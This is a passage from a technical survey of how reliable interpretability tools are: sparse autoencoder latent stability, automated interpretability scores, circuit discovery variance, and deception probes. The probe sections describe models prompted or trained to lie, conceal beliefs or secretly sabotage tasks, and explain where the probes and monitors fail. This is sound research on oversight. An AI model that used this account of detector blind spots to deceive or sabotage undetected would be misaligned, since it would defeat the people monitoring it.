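Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with an SAE of 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

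The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained with different seeds. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An operator who trains a single SAE will therefore miss features that another seed would have revealed.

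Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should routinely measure it. They pair the latents of two SAEs in a similar way and report an average similarity of about 0.80 between pairs for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This contradicts the 42% less directly than it may seem to, because an average of 0.80 could arise if 70% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 30% had a similarity of only 0.33. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, and for each design they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. Their result shows what careful tuning can achieve, as they intended, but an SAE trained without that tuning may be less consistent.

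The breakdown by frequency matters more for safety. Latents active between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 across seeds, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. If a model rarely deceives people, a latent for deception could belong to the least consistent group.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Together, however, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Different sets of latents can cover the same region, just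 as two surveyors can fully describe the same field using different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data, but they do not claim that it accounts for every unstable latent.

The information may remain even if the individual latent disappears, which is partly reassuring, but an operator who searches the latents one at a time could still miss it. A small average effect is also weak evidence that a latent is unimportant for safety, since a latent that matters in only a few conversations would have a small average effect.

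The studies disagree about which design is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, and offer a theoretical argument for TopK's consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the older design with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents but worse reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK. The studies used different models, tuning and measures of consistency, any of which could explain the disagreement.

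More training data makes latents more reproducible, but an operator who watches only the reconstruction error could easily stop too early. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer still at 50 million, but only 2% of the latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents remained unstable.

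### Automated interpretability scores

No team can read the evidence for 100,000 latents by hand, so one language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description, and another tests the description. In a detection test, for example, the second model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent. A high score is supposed to mean that the latent is interpretable.

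The ETH Zürich study *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much these scores depend on the procedure. Using four kinds of score on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger open model, the researchers varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. For every score and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE design did. In one test, where a language model predicts the latent's value on each token, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia-160M, and the SAE design for less than 7%.

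They summarised the reliability of each score with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents is how much one latent's score varies when the procedure changes. An intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1 means that the scores reflect only lasting differences between latents, and values below 0.5 count as poor. ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero.

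| What changed | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B | Token prediction, Pythia-160M | Token prediction, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random draw | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Describing model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

A low ICC across corpora can be legitimate, since a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. That explanation doesn't apply to a low ICC across random draws. The ICC also falls when the latents are all about equally interpretable, because they then differ too little for the scores to separate them. A low ICC would matter less if people used only the average score, which was fairly stable, but they also use the scores to select latents for closer study. For three of the four scores, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on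 another about as much as chance would predict.

Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scoring model fixed, examined one layer of each model and used at most 267 latents per condition, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other setups. They recommend repeating the evaluation on several random draws and reporting the ICC before comparing SAEs. They also ask researchers to state the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the describing model.

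Even a stable score may not show that the SAE has found anything real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, many latents received high detection scores. Few of those latents reappeared across seeds, so in this case the stability test revealed a failure that the interpretability score did not.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted what the SAE could learn and left the model unchanged. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at random values. In a softer version, they let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with the random starting points at 0.8 or higher. On Gemma-2-2B, the softer version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal BatchTopK SAE. It also matched the normal SAE at causal editing, a test in which researchers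 change one fact in the model's output and try to keep the others unchanged.

The softer version is less random than it sounds, since a similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees. The fully frozen decoder did worse at causal editing, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74. But it matched the normal SAE at classifying texts with a single latent, where both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225. This match also weakens the support for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's preferred L0, which rests partly on a similar classification test.

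Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

### Reporting that no deception feature was found

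Suppose an operator trains one SAE on a model, generates descriptions of its latents, searches them for deception and finds nothing. That result is true of the dictionary but is much weaker evidence about the model. The dictionary may have been too narrow to include a deception feature, or its L0 so low that the feature was mixed into several latents. It may also have contained a deception latent with a misleading description. And if the model never deceives anyone in ordinary web text, an SAE trained on such text gets no training signal to learn the feature.

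Training more SAEs with different seeds makes a search less likely to miss a feature, but it helps little if the feature rarely appears in any run. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in each run, one SAE misses it 70% of the time, while five all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and ten 3%. If the chance is 2%, because the feature is rare or the dictionary too narrow, all ten still miss it 82% of the time. Before relying on a negative result, an operator should run the same procedure on a model that researchers have trained to deceive. If the search fails there too, finding nothing in the original model is hardly evidence of honesty. If it succeeds, the negative result is somewhat stronger evidence, although a naturally deceptive model might represent deception differently.

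Paulo and Belrose, like Leask and colleagues, take the pragmatic view that an SAE need not reveal the model's true features as long as it is useful for a task. Usefulness is enough when someone can check the outcome without trusting the SAE. An audit team can use a latent as a lead and then look for the behaviour it suggests. A developer who adjusts a latent to change a model's behaviour can measure the change in the model's output. Someone who wants a classifier can test an SAE-based one on labelled examples and compare it with a simpler probe. That comparison is worth making because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two studies in which SAEs did worse than such supervised methods.

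A dictionary's usefulness is not enough to support a claim that something is absent, because there is no outcome to check. It is also not enough when a claim depends on particular latents being the same in two laboratories or two versions of a model. Ghosh and colleagues advise testing reproducibility explicitly whenever researchers study individual latents. Song and colleagues similarly argue that, in safety verification, anyone who calls a dictionary stable enough should say how stable it is and show the measurement.

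## Analysis choices in circuit discovery

Circuit researchers study a model's own parts instead of a learned dictionary. These parts are fixed, but the operator still has to decide what counts as the behaviour, how to disable a connection, and how large an effect a connection must have to be included in the circuit.

### How researchers find a circuit

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so almost any component can influence any later one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, and Mahale counts 32,491 connections, or edges, between its parts.

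The operator first chooses a narrow task. The most studied is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete a sentence such as "After Ana and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to" with "Ana". The operator also needs a contrast, usually a corrupted prompt that keeps the sentence structure but removes the repeated name that shows who the answer is, for example by using three different names.

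The operator then runs the model on both prompts and records its activations. In a third run, the operator uses the original prompt again but replaces the value on one edge with the value from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Ana" over "Tom" drops sharply, that edge matters. Disabling part of a model in this way is called ablation.

Testing every edge separately takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Many operators therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects at once:

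score of an edge ≈ (corrupted activation − original activation) × gradient of the output measure

The gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change, so the estimate can be poor when the change is large. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The operator averages the scores over many prompts, keeps the edges with the largest ones and ablates the rest to see whether the remaining circuit still does the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define a common test score, faithfulness, as

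faithfulness = (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the full model's output)

where both changes are from the corrupted prompt to the original one. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole effect.

| Step | Choice | Common options |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task | Prompts | Sentence templates, number of examples |
| Set the task | Contrast | Swapped names, unrelated names, random noise |
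| Ablate | Unit | Whole component or single edge |
| Ablate | Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value from a corrupted prompt |
| Ablate | Positions | Every word or selected ones |
| Score | Output measure | Gap between two answers, change in all probabilities |
| Score | Method | Exact ablation, EAP, EAP-IG |
| Select | Cut-off | Minimum score or fixed number of edges |

### Faithfulness depends on the test

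Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same ablation method. They then retested the best-known IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when its discoverers tested it. The score could exceed 100% or fall below zero under other reasonable methods.

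The result even depended on whether the operator averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4.0 higher than the wrong one on one prompt and 0.5 higher on another, while the circuit scores it 3.0 and 1.5 higher. An operator who averages first gets 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average. An operator who calculates a percentage for each prompt gets 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

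Some of these choices change which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues write that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology", meaning the way a component's value is replaced to test whether it matters. They examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the letters. Replacing the edge's value with zero destroys that information and breaks the program, so by this test the edge belongs to the circuit. Replacing it with the value from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by this test the edge does not belong. Three search algorithms that used the second kind of ablation had scored imperfectly against the circuit defined by the first kind, but all three scored perfectly against the circuit defined by the second.

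A more permissive test can also make a poor circuit look accurate. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every edge leaving a selected component instead of only the selected edges.

Even if researchers agreed on a test, the best-scoring circuit might not be the right one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports 1,680 runs of four discovery methods on 14 tasks with a known reference circuit. Faithfulness sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one, even when both were the same size and came from the same method.

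### The flip rate

Mahale measured how these choices affect a statement a company might file about its model under the EU's AI Act. The study varied seven settings for GPT-2 small on the IOI task: the quantity used to score edges (seven options), the ablation method (seven), the type of corrupted prompt (four), the metric for judging the circuit (four), the threshold on that metric (three), the prompt format (two) and the random seed that selects the prompts (five). Every option came from a published implementation. Some ablation methods ignore the corrupted prompt, which reduced the full grid to 18,480 specifications. A bug in the software library made one scoring option crash every time, leaving 15,840.

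A simple program turned each circuit into a statement about whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale finalized this program and the analysis plan before the main run. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 specifications, and the other 7,561 each produced a statement.

The flip rate F is the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. If N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that produce statement c, then

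F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten analysts study the same model, and six answer "early layers", three "late layers" and one "middle layers". Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 27 disagree, so the flip rate is 60%. The formula gives the same result: 1 − (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9) = 1 − 36/90 = 60%.

In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the circuit was distributed and in the early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications. The second most common, that it was sparse and in the late layers, came from 28.5% and contradicts the first.

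| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same prompt format | 72.3% |
| Same type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Same threshold | 70.7% |
| Same scoring quantity | 70.2% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out of the statement and held fixed | 27.1% |

Standardising any one setting therefore helps only a little, and it would be easy to choose the wrong one. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt explained 79% of the variation in circuit size. The metric explained less than 1% of that variation, even though it mattered most for the statement.

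### How well the result holds up

Much of the contradiction comes from circuit size. Two thirds of the circuits behind the most common statement had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of all the edges in the model. A third of all the circuits had only ten edges. The smallest circuits were right on about half the examples, which is no better than guessing if the choice is between two names.

The flip rate counts every specification equally, including those at both extremes, which an experienced analyst would probably reject. But the extremes do not account for the whole result. Among the 1,888 specifications that gave circuits of 50 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate at any one size was still between 43% and 58%. The 27% figure is lower partly because all the circuits with 10,000 edges received the same statement.

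The discarded specifications are another concern because the discard rate varied so much by metric. Only 0.3% of specifications failed to produce a circuit under comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers without the circuit, compared with 78% under sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, specifications using comprehensiveness made up 52% of the final pool instead of the planned 25%. A different threshold rule could have given a noticeably different flip rate.

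Mahale also chose how to translate circuits into statements. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between the size classes changed, and the coarsest statement tested, which had two possible values, still flipped in 39.5% of pairs. None of these statements describes the steps of the computation, and a description of those steps might be more or less stable.

The circuits do contain information, since at a fixed size their statements flipped in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen edges. In the pooled figures, the circuits' statements flipped more often than those for random edges (73.2% compared with 67.7%), because a large random circuit touches every component and always receives the same statement.

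The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M. Li and Subramani (2026) found similar instability in larger models. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they extracted circuits from five models with roughly two to four billion parameters, on six tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two scoring methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods, EAP-IG, gave circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56.

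They also found that ablating one task's circuit harmed other tasks almost as much as the task itself. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. If an operator ablates a supposed deception circuit and the model deceives less, the operator should therefore check whether the model has also become worse at other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that few neurons recurred.

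### Noise and non-identifiability

Two operators can get different circuits because their estimates are noisy or because the question has several correct answers. More data can reduce only the disagreement that comes from noise.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation often exceeded the average. Small differences in score then change which edges pass the cut-off. When they repeatedly drew new datasets from the same examples, the resulting circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 draws.

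Other settings could change a circuit almost completely. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must complete a range of years with a later year, two versions of the analysis produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the examples, so their error rates were no basis for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues point out that such instability is consistent with there being no unique answer but does not prove that there isn't one.

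A better choice of method can avoid some of the noise. Wu and colleagues developed a scoring method that weights the gradient at each point between the two prompts by how far the activation moves there. When the data changed, its circuits were often more stable than those from EAP-IG, and otherwise about as stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that guarantees stability against limited edits to the dataset, although the operator still has to choose the other settings.

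Differences between sentence templates remained even with a better estimator. For one grammar task in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because nobody can test every phrasing. Méloux and colleagues found milder effects from paraphrasing, with an average overlap of 0.80, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

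Several answers can be correct even without noise. For example, suppose component A is in an early layer and component B is in a late one, and the output is the larger of their values. Both values are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

- If the operator ablates one component at a time, the output stays at 1, so neither component seems to matter.
- If the operator starts from the corrupted prompt and restores one component at a time, the output rises to 1 in each case, so both seem to matter.
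- If the operator removes components for good as soon as they prove unnecessary, the first one tested goes and the other stays.

The last operator reports a circuit in either the early or the late layers, depending only on which component came first. Both circuits reproduce the output perfectly, and no amount of data would show that either is wrong.

This is called non-identifiability. In earlier work summarised by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

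### Different circuits, same computation

If many circuits are correct, the differences between them may not matter. Two circuits could perform the same computation through interchangeable edges. Low edge overlap would then overstate how much they disagree.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found good evidence of this in a copying task, where a model sees a sequence of words and must continue it when the sequence restarts. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequency. The average overlap between circuits for different frequencies was as low as 0.37 in the largest model, but it was only 0.39 between circuits for the same frequency. Edges found only in the circuits for one frequency improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on that one. In every model except the smallest, edges shared by most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the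 circuits' accuracy. The researchers also trained small networks that did use different parts for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

Mahale's reply is that the circuits in the IOI study did not behave alike. Two circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong 60% of the time, but some agreement occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

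If two circuits each answer correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of examples and kappa is zero. Mahale found an average kappa of 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because the smallest circuits were close to guessing and a kappa near zero was to be expected. For circuits that are right 95% of the time, kappa depends heavily on the few errors, which the ablation may have caused. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that several IOI circuits kept at least 97% of the full model's correct choices but reproduced only 11% to 42% of its errors. Two circuits could therefore use the same main mechanism and still fail on different examples, so kappa shows that the circuits behave differently but not that their mechanisms differ.

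The two studies also differed in the circuits they compared. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery algorithm with one threshold per model for their main results, and in every model but the smallest, all circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and kept many inaccurate circuits. The differences may well be superficial among accurate circuits from one method but substantial among circuits from different methods.

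How researchers compare circuits can also affect the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the ten most important attention heads in two versions of a model trained on logical proofs. The overlap was high when a fixed rule broke ties between heads but fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The groups of connections in the same circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance.

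Even if two circuits perform the same computation, a statement about where it happens can be unreliable. In the example with A and B, one operator would report the early layers and another the late layers, so an auditor who needs to know which part of the model to monitor would get contradictory advice.

### A test for filing a circuit

Published work already contains disagreements of this kind. Mahale cites an example from *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for common guidelines: two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found both partly correct.

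As a remedy, Mahale proposes a criterion called filability. The company lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs every combination of these settings. The most common statement is filable at tolerance α if at least 1 − α of these specifications produce it. The IOI result, at 41.1%, fails at all three tolerances Mahale tested (5%, 10% and 20%), the loosest of which requires 80%.

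This criterion is attractive because a regulator does not have to decide which setting is correct. But the loosest tolerance is permissive, since a statement with a share of 80% would still flip in about a third of pairs. The criterion also measures only agreement. In Mahale's own control, random sets of 1,000 or more edges always produced the same statement, so they would pass at any tolerance while explaining nothing. A company could improve its result by listing only settings that give very large circuits. To prevent this, the criterion would need a limit on circuit size and a minimum accuracy, and someone other than the company would have to approve the list of settings.

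## Training prompts, layers and thresholds in deception probes

A deception probe learns whatever separates its honest training examples from its dishonest ones, so the operator's choice of examples largely determines what it detects.

### From examples to an alarm

Many deception probes follow a recipe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used it as their baseline in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

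The operator instructs the model to "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or gives the same instruction with "deceptive" instead of "honest". The operator inserts the same statement as the model's reply in both cases, so only the instruction differs. The operator ignores the statement's last five tokens, because a statement that begins "The blue whale is the..." can still turn out true or false.

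For each remaining token, the operator records the activations at one layer as a vector h. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b that bring

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

close to 1 under the deceptive instruction and close to 0 under the honest one. To score a new reply, the operator pools its tokens, usually by averaging. Finally, the operator sets a threshold, and any reply that scores above it raises an alarm.

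Researchers mostly report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but using a probe as an alarm requires choosing a threshold.

### How much each choice matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and calculated how much of the variation in AUC came from each of four choices. They then repeated the analysis on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

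| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used as replies | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on which options were compared. The researchers wrote dozens of prompt pairs but tried only three layers of Gemma, all between about halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared layers further apart, at one fifth and two thirds of the depth of a Mistral model. Moving to the later layer cut the AUC from 0.64 to 0.31 on one dataset and raised it from 0.40 to 0.56 on another. An operator's choice of layer can therefore still matter, despite the low share for layers.

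Some of Natarajan and colleagues' prompt pairs targeted one of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best pair varied across their ten test datasets. On the dataset from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, the default prompts gave an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while prompts about lying under pressure gave 0.697. Reversing the default probe's scores would have given 0.626, but an operator would need labelled lies to know to reverse them. On a dataset where researchers had told the model to lie, the default prompts already gave 0.984.

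Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the facts made little difference. But a probe that detected only the instruction would produce the same pattern. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control in which the inserted replies stated nothing that could be true or false, and probes could still distinguish which instruction the model had received.

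The activations contain enough information to separate the examples. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the AUC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The difficulty is getting a probe to work on examples unlike those in its training data.

### Choosing a probe after the test

The default probe had an average AUC of 0.689 across the ten datasets, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues chose the latter using 150 held-out examples from three of the ten test datasets, which may have raised its score slightly. When they picked the best type-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results, the average was 0.797.

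That last figure is a ceiling, as the researchers call it, because choosing the probes required the test answers. An auditor examining a new model doesn't have those answers. If the auditor did have plenty of labelled lies from the right setting, training on them directly would be better.

Choosing the probe with the highest score also selects partly for luck. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 16 measured scores will then be about 0.75 on average.

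Luck doesn't explain all of the improvement. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and tested it on the other. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On test data they created for each of the 16 types of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for eight types, compared with about three by chance, and beat the default probe for 12. They suggest that an operator who knows the type of deception in advance could reach the ceiling. It seems safer to conclude that matching often helps, because they produced the test replies by prompting the model to act out each type, which resembles how they trained the probes, and an auditor may not know what type to expect.

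Training prompts that work better for one model may also work worse for another. In *Did you lie?*, an AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried the more varied training examples on 31 models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies cleared. The median fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for its predecessor, Qwen 3.5 27B.

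### Control tasks

Researchers who used probes to study grammar had already faced the problem of distinguishing what a model represents from what a probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, in which the operator gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% of the parts of speech right but also 90% of the random labels, its selectivity is only seven percentage points, and memorisation could account for much of its success.

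Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but much less selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but would always have the same label in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

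Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a version that shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so position information gives a probe no advantage. The real probes' AUC was still 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average than the controls'.

Random labels test whether a probe can memorise, but they don't reveal confounders, which are other differences between the honest and dishonest examples. For example, a probe that only detects role play can do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which gives it high selectivity. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies probes for leaked test questions, therefore adds a second control, the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets.

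### Role play and different kinds of lie

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth. They first compared the characters' false answers with true answers that the model gave as an ordinary assistant. In this comparison, a probe can succeed by recognising the character's prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt, which removes that clue.

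In a separate test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. For example, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
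| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes apparently learned to associate truth with obeying instructions. The researchers' own probe did well on the formatting test partly because they had trained it on true answers that disobey an instruction. Its success with the characters is more impressive. Still, passing such tests doesn't rule out a confounder that nobody has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the study's confounder tests, but its AUC was 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

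The result also depends on how a study defines a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it, because a user could be misled either way. Natarajan and colleagues treat alarms on harmless fiction as errors. The same alarm could therefore count as correct in one study and as an error in the other.

Moustafa and colleagues trained probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No single kind of lie was the best training data for every dataset, and a mixture of all three was never the best. Using sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of activations made little difference. On replies in which a model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, a logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.13 to 0.14, while a probe trained on part of that dataset reached about 0.94.

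They also measured the share of lies detected, using p above 0.5 as the threshold. On another dataset, the later-layer probe detected 76% of the lies, but its AUC was just 0.31, so it must have flagged an even larger share of the honest replies. Without the false-alarm rate, a detection rate doesn't show whether a probe can tell lies from honest replies.

All these lies came from prompts or training that researchers had designed, and a probe's accuracy can also depend on how a lie was produced. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning showed the belief. The prompt-pair probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, close to guessing. Cooney and colleagues' own "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

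### Effective detection of sabotage

The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. They trained probes on far more varied data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. Their largest probes combine information from several layers and many tokens, so they are no longer linear.

Researchers tested the probes on agents doing ordinary computer tasks, some of which had been told to secretly complete a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe AUCs were 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read only the agent's visible actions. The practical difference was larger. At a 1%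 false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen agent, the share of steps flagged after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a strong text monitor.

This is good evidence that a general deception probe is possible. Performance was still improving at the largest training set. On most of the large models, even the linear probes came within 0.05 of the best AUC, so the data probably mattered more than the probe design. Moustafa and colleagues' discouraging result with mixed lies came from only 1,000 examples.

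The saboteurs had the secret instruction in their context, so a probe could pick up traces of the instruction instead of signs of deception. This shortcut is less useful because the honest examples included steps from before the sabotage began. The researchers also set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate using the test's own honest steps, which guaranteed that rate on the test. They acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real use.

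Whether a probe catches a lie can also depend on how the prompt describes the user. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. At a 2% false-alarm rate, their probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2% when it described a free user. An auditor who tested only the free-user prompt would have missed almost all of the false denials.

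### Thresholds and rare lies

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe detects 95% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 100,000 replies, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

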